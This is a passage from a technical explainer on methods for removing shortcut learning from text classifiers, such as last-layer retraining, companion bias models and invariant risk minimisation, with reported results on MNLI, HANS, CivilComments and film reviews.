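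This repair appears to work because the new data is balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer brought no improvement when the new data had the same imbalance as the training data. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that fresh data helps because a network squeezes together the hidden states of its training examples. The method also needs useful features to reuse. If a perfect watermark had kept a classifier from learning much about the wording, new weights in the last layer could not supply the missing features.

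### A companion model that knows only the cue

Another repair trains the main model together with a small companion that receives only the known cues. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to add up to one:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*_main(*y* | text) · *p*_bias(*y* | cues)

With two classes, multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the log-odds. In the constructed reviews, the companion would learn 2.77*m* − 1.39 from the mark, leaving the main model to learn *s*, the contribution of the wording. Developers then discard the companion and use the main model.

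Ravuru and Srivastava combined this method with extra weight for rare combinations of cue and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test with misleading word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. Accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

The repaired BERT still often used the shortcut. Its accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailment in HANS rose from 10%, 1% and 5% to 55%, 19% and 35%, respectively. The 55% figure varied by about 19 points between training runs.

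### Why the best repair differed by task

Retraining the last layer worked best on CivilComments but failed for BERT on MNLI, where it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and accuracy in the worst combination of label and negation from 62% to 38%. The companion method did better on MNLI and HANS but reached only about 66% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues explain the difference. Mentions of identity point to one label, and BERT's hidden states already separate toxic comments from others well, so new last-layer weights are enough. The cues in MNLI are patterns across two sentences that point to three different labels, and a new last layer can't separate them.

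Another of their experiments partly supports this. Training all of BERT on the balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst MNLI group to 69%, so the fixed hidden states do seem to have been an obstacle there. But it raised HANS accuracy by only about 4 points, so letting the hidden states change was not enough to match the companion method.

A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Compared with versions that used simpler ways of finding cues, UNMASK's companion method wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities, with accuracy up to 6.1 points higher, but missed more toxic ones, with accuracy up to 5.9 points lower.

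### Training on several sources

The repairs above need a known cue, or at least a way to build groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs two or more sources in which the cue's strength differs. It minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ · (∂*R*ₑ/∂*c*)²]

where *R*ₑ is the loss on source *e* and *c* is a number, set to 1, that multiplies all the model's logits. The penalty is zero if making the logits slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss on any source. If the Chinese line marked 90% of positive reviews in one source and 70% in another, with the proportions reversed for negative reviews, no single weight for the line would suit both. A large λ therefore pushes the model towards wording that means the same everywhere.

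In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews, with "Morgan Freeman" planted mostly in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No planted actor | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

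IRM greatly reduced the effect of the names but also reduced performance on unaltered reviews by 4 points. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 reduced performance less, but the classifier still relied on the names for most of the original effect. The researchers trained only a last layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT, so the results may differ when the whole model is trained.

### Testing the repaired model

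Higher accuracy doesn't show that a repair removed the shortcut, so the analyst should repeat the edits after the repair. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for BERT on MNLI, using rewritten pairs held out of training. Retraining the last layer reduced the average effect of removing a cue by 62%, and the basic companion method by 52%, with large differences between runs.

By this measure, retraining the last layer looks like the better repair, although it made BERT worse at the task. The retrained model may just be less confident, which would make its probabilities change less after any edit, even if it relied on the cue as much as before. Comparing the cue's effect with the effect of an edit that should change the answer, such as removing a "not" that matters, would help distinguish lower confidence from less reliance on the cue.
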